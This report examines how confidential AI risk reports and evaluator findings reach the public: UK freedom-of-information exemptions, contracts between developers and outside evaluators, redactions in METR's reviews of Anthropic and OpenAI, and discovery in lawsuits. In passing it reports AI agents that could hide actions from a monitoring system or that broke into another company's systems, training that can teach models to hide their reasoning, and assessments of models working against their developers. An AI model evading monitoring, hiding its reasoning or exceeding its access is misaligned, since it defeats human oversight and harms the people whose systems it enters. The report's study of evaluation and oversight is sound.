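The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute lets it demand a model or a document, so the developer and the institute agree on the terms for sharing the example report. Those terms can limit who reads the report, forbid copying and require the institute to return it. A developer can also decline to share anything, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

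Once the institute has a copy, anyone can request it from the department under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The department has 20 working days to respond, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. Two of the Act's exemptions from disclosure would matter most.

Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. The information must be confidential in nature, and the recipient must have known or agreed that it should stay private. A written agreement with the institute would usually meet the second requirement. The exemption is absolute, so the department does not apply the Act's usual public interest test. But a court would not enforce a confidence if the public interest in disclosure were strong enough, so the department has to consider whether that defence would succeed. If the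 incident account revealed a serious danger that the developer was hiding from its customers, section 41 might not protect it.

Section 43 protects trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. The risk of harm must be real and significant. Even then, the department must release the information if the public interest in release is at least as strong as the public interest in secrecy. The department should base its case for withholding on evidence from the developer, not on its own guesses about harm.

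Section 41 covers only information from outside, so it fits poorly with results that the institute produced itself. If the institute ran tests and found that a planned safeguard failed, the department would probably have to rely on section 43, or on an exemption for research that it intends to publish. A developer could argue that the results reveal confidential facts about a model it supplied in confidence. That argument is more persuasive for a detailed account of how the safeguard works than for a pass or fail result.

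Agreements between the institute and developers are also less protected from disclosure than the documents developers supply under them. In Derry City Council v. Information Commissioner (2006), the council had refused to release the terms on which Ryanair used its airport. The Information Tribunal held that section 41 did not apply, because parties who negotiate a contract create its terms together and neither obtains them from the other. It accepted that release could harm commercial interests, but found that the public interest favoured disclosure. By the same reasoning, a journalist might obtain the clauses on what the institute can publish, although technical details that the developer supplied for an annex could remain confidential.

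The institute's security work makes further exemptions relevant. Information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is exempt whatever the public interest in disclosing it. Another exemption covers confidential information from a foreign government, which could protect a document that an American agency passed to the institute.

If a journalist requested the example report from both governments, and the developer had a written confidentiality agreement with the British institute, the likely results would be:

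| Content | Request to the European Commission | Request to the British government |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Released, except where the developer shows how a rival would benefit | Withheld unless already public |
| Architecture details | Withheld | Withheld |
| Incident account | Partly released, unless this would undermine an investigation | Withheld, unless the public interest would justify breaking the confidence |
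| Planned safeguards | Withheld where details would help rivals or attackers | Withheld |

Section 41 protection depends mainly on whether the developer shared the information in confidence, while the EU's commercial interests exception requires specific harm. The UK may therefore keep more of the report from the public than the EU does, even though the developer submitted it voluntarily.

The developer has weaker procedural rights in Britain if officials decide to release the report anyway. Official guidance encourages departments to consult the companies concerned, but only the person who made the request can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act. The developer would have to seek an injunction in the ordinary courts, and could do so in time only if the department had told it about the planned release. In its agreement with the institute, the developer should therefore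 ask for written notice of every request and enough time to go to court before any release.

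## What contract terms bind outside evaluators?

Private evaluators can't compel a developer to hand over documents, so their contracts largely determine what they see and what they can publish. These contracts varied widely in 2026. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without permission, but it has to remove certain details if Anthropic requires it. Some other evaluators need the developer's approval for every report.

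### What a confidentiality agreement covers

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to keep confidential almost anything they learn about the company's business, products, technology or research. The terms also cover the outputs of unreleased models and whatever evaluators discover by using them, so an evaluator that runs its own test on an unreleased model has to keep the score confidential. This restriction on unreleased models applies only if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, so OpenAI loosens it by releasing the model.

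The excerpts exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else. One excerpt also ends the confidentiality duty after two years, except for trade secrets. Under that clause, an evaluator that had read the example report would have to keep the architecture details secret as long as they remained a trade secret, but after two years it might be free to discuss the incident itself. Another excerpt shows no time limit, so the evaluator would need to check which wording it had signed.

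A court can still order the disclosure of a document covered by a confidentiality agreement. The excerpt with the two-year limit allows an evaluator to disclose what a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must try to limit what it discloses and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

### Review, approval, redaction and delay

Contracts can give developers different degrees of control over an evaluator's report. Under a right of review, the developer reads a draft and comments on it, but the evaluator can ignore the comments. Under a right of approval, the evaluator can't publish until the developer agrees. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts give it a right of approval, which the company said it used to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Approval gives a developer the most control because the developer can block even a finding that contains no secrets. Unless the contract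 sets a deadline, the developer can do this by not replying.

Redaction by category gives the developer less control. The contract lists the kinds of information the developer can remove, such as customer data, and the evaluator publishes the rest. The evaluator's freedom depends on how narrow the list is. "Model architecture" is fairly specific, but "non-public information" could cover nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company.

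METR combined these methods when it assessed four developers in early 2026. It gave each developer a private report, asked the developer to approve the release of particular non-public information, and then wrote the public report itself. The developers could withhold facts but had no right to approve METR's conclusions. Withholding facts can still weaken a conclusion, because readers can't check it.

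A publication delay gives the developer time to fix a problem before attackers read about it. OpenAI asks for this time in its principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The case for a delay is strong when a finding could help someone defeat a safeguard. For example, in an assessment that ended on 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

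METR and Redwood released a summary on 22 October. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A ten-week wait is probably acceptable for a flaw in a monitoring system that will stay in use. It would be much too long if the finding affected whether OpenAI should release a model the following week.

### Controls on people and conversations

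A developer can't redact what an evaluator's staff remember, so contracts also control who does the work and how. For example, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for excluding someone with ties to a rival, but a developer that didn't have to give reasons could also use its right of approval to exclude a critic.

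A cooling-off period limits what other work someone can do for a set time after seeing a company's secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest among its protocols. The EU, by contrast, lets advisers in AI Act investigations join a competitor if they tell the Commission.

Company devices and on-site work make it harder to copy documents. During the July and August assessment, researchers from METR and Redwood had an escort on site and used OpenAI laptops that never left the building. Such arrangements protect files well but may discourage employees from speaking frankly, especially if a colleague is in the room. Reuters reported that METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews.

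OpenAI also controls how Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, can use what OpenAI employees tell it. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

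Attestation protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark that readers might take for the company's official position. It also helps the evaluator, because a formal statement is better evidence than a conversation. But an employee is often most useful when they know something their managers haven't acknowledged, and the evaluator then has to find independent proof or leave the information out.

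### Who sets the terms?

The one-page White House accord of September 2026 lists independent evaluation among four safety measures, according to Reuters. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how developers should run the reviews. Since it also sets no rules on publication, a signatory could arguably keep its pledge by hiring an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish anything.

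Evaluators have tried to set minimum conditions themselves. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI assessment in its final report. This should help readers compare the assessment with others, but any restrictions would still apply.

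In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

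Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

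Much of the Reuters account holds up after the replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and OpenAI's own 2025 excerpts include a requirement for written approval before publication. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the dates and the course of the talks, so outsiders can't tell how much each company changed its position, or why. Public criticism may have helped, but Reuters says the change in Anthropic's talks came before its story appeared.

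### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that evaluators can examine material the company won't publish itself, such as details of computing power and training, and then publish evidence and conclusions. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess.

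Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier so far, has similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. It compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

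Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits to METR. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026), a shorter Reuters story, and UA.News describe them as subjects that Anthropic can redact from reports. Both could be accurate, since people with access to internal systems may come across architecture details they were not supposed to see. But if METR can't look at the architecture at all, it may miss a risk that depends on it, and its report will contain no redaction to alert readers.

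SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

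Starting new evaluators in the first tier is defensible because a reviewer who doesn't know a company's systems may misread them or publish a secret without recognising it. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to avoid annoying the company while Anthropic can still block its report. Anthropic could reduce this problem by setting a fixed end date for the approval period.

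### OpenAI's November assessments

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), OpenAI said the organisations' assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord.

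Apollo has the most detailed assignment. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold or redact anything for being unfavourable. OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, in which case readers have to trust Apollo's judgement.

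Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. It can ask for more access during the assessment and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

Transluce's most restrictive term bans it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since rivals could learn from the results what it is developing. But a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and those may be the months when outsiders most need the information. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people who don't manage the company day to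 day will see them.

METR's assignment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

The table compares these agreements with SecureBio's and with the assessment that METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI in the summer.

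| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits on access | Who decides on publication | Can it disclose or contest redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | METR | Yes, in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | A narrow scope | Anthropic, which must approve the report | Only in text that Anthropic approves |
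| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts and OpenAI devices | The parties agreed on a broad public summary | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only | Apollo | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on any further requests | Transluce, but only for released models | It can report a meaningful effect on its conclusions and take disputes to the board committee |
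| METR at OpenAI, from November | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | Other training runs, in the first phase | METR | It can disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's standard practice |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI has announced few details | Goodfire | It can disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's standard practice |

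A developer must read a report before redacting it, so in practice it receives the full text in each case. After the summer assessment, OpenAI had a 61-page report, while the public had only the summary. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This looks much like contract work to thezvi.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service staff use at work.

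Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo can speak to employees on a list that OpenAI approves, and can suggest additions. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have good reason to avoid Apollo, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

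Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of the scope or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support the article's main factual points. Terms can reasonably differ, because someone who studies training records needs different access from someone who reviews test design. The objection to OpenAI's control over scope is more serious, because if a developer doesn't let anyone investigate a question, there are no findings to redact. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

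### Would evaluators carry secrets to rivals?

Developers mainly worry that evaluators' staff could take what they learn to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI. Applying such a bar to whole organisations would exclude one of the most experienced evaluators, so it would have to apply to individual researchers instead.

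Developers can reasonably worry that an evaluator working with several of them will pass ideas from one to another. Its staff may see more unreleased models than any one company's engineers do, and could reveal an idea without meaning to. For example, someone who knows that an approach failed at one company might steer another away from it just by asking a question. The first company might never find out, and would have trouble proving it if it did.

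METR's precautions address much of the risk of leaks. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small group inside METR can see. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. METR also creates a separate private copy of its evaluation code for each project, so a leak from one is less likely to expose another.

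METR's training deals with less obvious leaks. Staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They are warned that they can reveal a secret through a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen, or by telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model. METR also warns them about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. It keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

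METR has had security problems, however. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for public models and spent METR's credits, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group got sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Attackers who want a developer's secrets may try a small nonprofit first. This risk supports requiring company devices and on-site reading more than it supports restricting what evaluators publish.

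Developers already accept a similar risk from their own employees, who know far more than an evaluator and often move to competitors. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from taking another job, so a cooling-off period that barred an evaluator's employee from joining a competitor might be unenforceable. An evaluator could more safely promise not to assign that employee to another developer's models for several months. This would be a minor inconvenience for a large evaluator but a serious problem for one with only a few qualified staff.

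These concerns justify controls on access, copying and staff movements, but not a right to approve the evaluator's conclusions, because an evaluator can report that a safeguard failed without explaining how a competitor could build a better one. If the evidence of a risk would itself be valuable to rivals, the developer could remove the technical passage and let the evaluator say what kind of information is missing and whether it disagrees with the removal. METR's agreement with Anthropic works roughly this way.

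Publishing a verdict without its evidence has limits, though. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that verification can't work well yet because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, so safety standards can't rest on the private judgement of a few people. On this view, a right to disclose redactions is valuable mainly because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust.

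Evaluators may also hold back when no contract requires it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood investigated a July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Better publication terms would not remove that pressure as long as developers choose their evaluators. A law that guarantees access, as Illinois's audit law will from 2028, would help more, although developers there will still choose their auditors.

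### The example report under different contracts

Suppose an evaluator reads the example report and concludes that one of the planned safeguards would not have prevented the incident. Under a contract like SecureBio's, the developer could refuse to approve the finding, which would stop the evaluator from making it public.

Under terms like METR's at Anthropic, which expressly cover incidents, the evaluator could publish the finding and describe the incident. The developer could remove architecture details and any customer's data, but the evaluator could tell readers about the removals and say that the architecture helped explain why the safeguard would fail. The developer would have no right to remove the account of the incident merely because it was embarrassing.

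Apollo's terms would also allow the evaluator to publish its conclusion, but the developer could redact confidential test scores that supported it. If the evaluator had learned the cause of the failure from an engineer, it would need a formal attestation or its own proof before publishing that explanation. Under Transluce's terms, what the evaluator could disclose would depend on the model. If the developer used the model only internally, the evaluator could report the finding to the board committee but not to the public.

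## What have developers redacted from outside reviews?

Most of the published record of redactions comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and describes in each review what Anthropic withheld. At first Anthropic cut a few passages, and METR thought most of them didn't matter to its conclusions. In November 2026 Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

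A developer can cut text from the public version of its own report or from the evaluator's review of that report. If it has already removed the sensitive passages from its report, it may have little reason to redact the review.

### March 2026: five missing passages

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied its full report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the five passages it withheld from the public. METR considered four questions about these redactions:

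- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave the public?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Does the missing text bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic's policy allows such a redaction, but California's stricter rule for published documents probably would not.

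Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for the fifth redaction, and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside.

Anthropic could also redact METR's review or veto it. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model in scale and training. None of METR's major conclusions depended on the lost detail.

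In its review, METR also published two facts that Anthropic's report had left out. Anthropic had told METR privately that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed for 4% of them. It had also admitted to methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed.

Readers learned less about other private answers. METR had objected that Anthropic did not explain why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained this privately and METR dropped the objection, but readers learned only that the explanation had satisfied METR. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included information from these exchanges in its report.

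METR first used the four criteria in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and persuaded Anthropic to tell the public more. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR asked for a summary because its own conclusions relied partly on that evidence. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the figure itself, which METR had not been able to verify directly.

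### May and October 2026: no redactions, but missing evidence

In May METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had summarised the survey results instead of publishing the responses, so there was nothing to redact. METR saw some of the underlying material but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

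METR used its access to find a mistake in Anthropic's summary of the survey. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic reported that no participant believed it met that threshold. Anthropic had followed up with five people whose first answers suggested otherwise, but METR learned privately that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR published this finding and expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

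Anthropic made no redactions in October either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter its conclusions. METR published the review five days after Anthropic announced the evaluator's employee-level access, but the review is not evidence of how the new terms work, because the work had begun earlier and Anthropic still had a veto.

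### November 2026: most of the key evidence

On 5 November METR published a much more ambitious study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

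Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

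In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because METR had found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Without that evidence, readers cannot tell whether another expert would have read it differently.

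Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The safety argument is reasonable, since if faster AI research is dangerous, a guide to it could be too. But both arguments are reasons to withhold the same text, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have published if no competitor stood to gain.

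That day, METR also released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had read both the public and private versions of the August report. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much research had accelerated, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

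*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of the report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording may have mattered because METR also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

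Readers can tell when a developer has marked a removed passage, but they have no reason to suspect that a complete sentence is worded less confidently in another version. Only someone who has read both versions can point out the difference, which is a good reason to give evaluators the full text even if they can't quote it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November study, a broader right than it has under the October agreement that embedded METR's staff. McCandlish says the study was separate from that arrangement. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should be a better guide to how much Anthropic can still remove.

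### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies could not veto the text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR offered this "silent exit" to protect its relationships with the companies. As a result, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left, perhaps because it disliked what METR had found.

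A company that stayed in the review could redact any non-public information about itself or ask METR to present it anonymously. Anonymous information is still useful in a report on the whole industry, but readers can't tell from it which company has a given problem.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that the companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims, which the report did not mark. In the March review, by contrast, METR had accounted for all five redactions. If a passage in the Frontier Risk Report has no note, readers can infer only that METR did not think anything crucial was missing.

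METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices give little reason to doubt them, but they make the report a poor basis for ranking the four companies on safety.

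### The GPT-5 and gpt-oss reviews

OpenAI made smaller cuts to two METR documents in 2025. The first was METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. They covered details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review of the text was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as robust oversight.

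In an assurance checklist, a developer confirms assumptions that an evaluator needs to make but can't easily test, for example that nobody trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The redactions therefore removed details about answers that had influenced METR's judgement, although they did not change its conclusions.

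Anthropic completed a similar checklist for the 2025 pilot, and METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. When a checklist stays private, the public depends on the evaluator to ask such follow-up questions.

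The second document was about gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and METR reviewed the method. METR made 17 recommendations, including one to set clear criteria for when a model's abilities count as dangerous.

METR's draft discussed how OpenAI had followed up on that recommendation and mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the contents of unreleased drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and said its conclusions had not changed.

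METR still reported its main criticism, that OpenAI had not published clear criteria and had not shared the internal thresholds it claimed to have. But the redaction removed some evidence of how OpenAI had revised its paper during the review. A rival could hardly have profited from comparing the draft with the final paper unless the draft contained technical details, so the comparison probably was not a trade secret. OpenAI could control its disclosure because of the nondisclosure agreement.

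### What can this record show?

The table covers only cuts to METR's own text, not to the developers' reports.

| METR document | Developer's power over METR's text | What METR removed or reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review before publication | Checklist details, reasoning extracts and background on an interim report |
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Review and approval | A comparison with an unreleased draft |
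| Sabotage report review, March 2026 | Veto and redaction | Part of one minor objection |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction or anonymity, but no approval | Various supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Research acceleration study, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

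Anthropic removed the least when it had the power to block publication entirely. The most likely explanation is that METR was mainly assessing arguments Anthropic had written with a public version in mind, so METR's reviews contained little secret information. The November study, by contrast, drew on raw data about unreleased models. A review may therefore have few redactions only because the evaluator saw or used little sensitive material. Evaluators may also leave material out of a draft because they expect the developer to object, and those omissions would not be counted as redactions.

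The record is also limited. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but no comparable review of a report by Google or Meta. Participation was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have refused. The record can't show how often developers redact text to avoid embarrassment, because METR is usually the only outside organization that has read the redacted passages.

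There are some reasons to trust METR's account. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for this work, although KSL notes that AI companies give it free access to models. It has also published statements that these companies can't have welcomed, including that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. But METR's work depends on continued access, so its judgement that a redaction is reasonable deserves less weight than its judgement that one is not.

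### How does a statement about redactions help?

An outside evaluator can confirm where a developer has removed text. Anthropic marked every redaction in place in its 2025 pilot report, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure that the rest of the report matched what METR had seen. California's law does not require an independent comparison of this kind.

A statement can also help readers decide how much to rely on a conclusion. In March, METR found that the missing passages had little influence on its views, so a sceptical reader could test most of the argument against the public text. METR's access and experience make its November estimate worth taking seriously, but readers can't check the evidence themselves. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

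Whether a redaction matters depends on what the evaluator was assessing. METR was assessing catastrophic risk, so when it calls a redaction unimportant, it means unimportant for that purpose. A description of how Anthropic filters its training data might not affect METR's view of sabotage risk but could still be very useful to an author who suspects the company copied their books.

Evaluators cannot account for evidence that the developer never showed them. In its checklist for the 2025 pilot, METR tried to address this by asking Anthropic to confirm that it had not withheld anything essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities, but METR could not publish the answer.

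## How can documents become public without the developer's consent?

Redaction rights bind only the people who agreed to them. METR can't publish a passage that Anthropic has cut, but a judge can order Anthropic to produce it, and a thief can leak it. Employees have usually promised to keep the company's secrets, but the law lets them report certain dangers or crimes to officials anyway. Apart from public records requests, these are the main ways confidential documents get out. A developer can also lose legal privilege over a lawyer's memo just by showing it to a regulator, even if nobody publishes it.

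### Discovery, protective orders and sealing

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial. This process, called discovery, reaches further than a public records request because it covers files the developer has never sent to anyone. The developer can withhold privileged communications and object to overly broad requests, but it can rarely refuse just because a document is confidential. The plaintiff can also subpoena outsiders, so an evaluator with a copy of the example report may have to produce it even if its contract with the developer requires confidentiality.

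Judges protect secrets in discovery mainly by limiting who can read them. Under a protective order, the parties mark sensitive documents and may use them only for the lawsuit. When competitors sue each other, often only outside lawyers and approved experts may see the most sensitive files. In Seattle Times v. Rhinehart (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid even a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery as a defendant. Most lawsuits settle before trial, so the public never sees most of what companies exchange.

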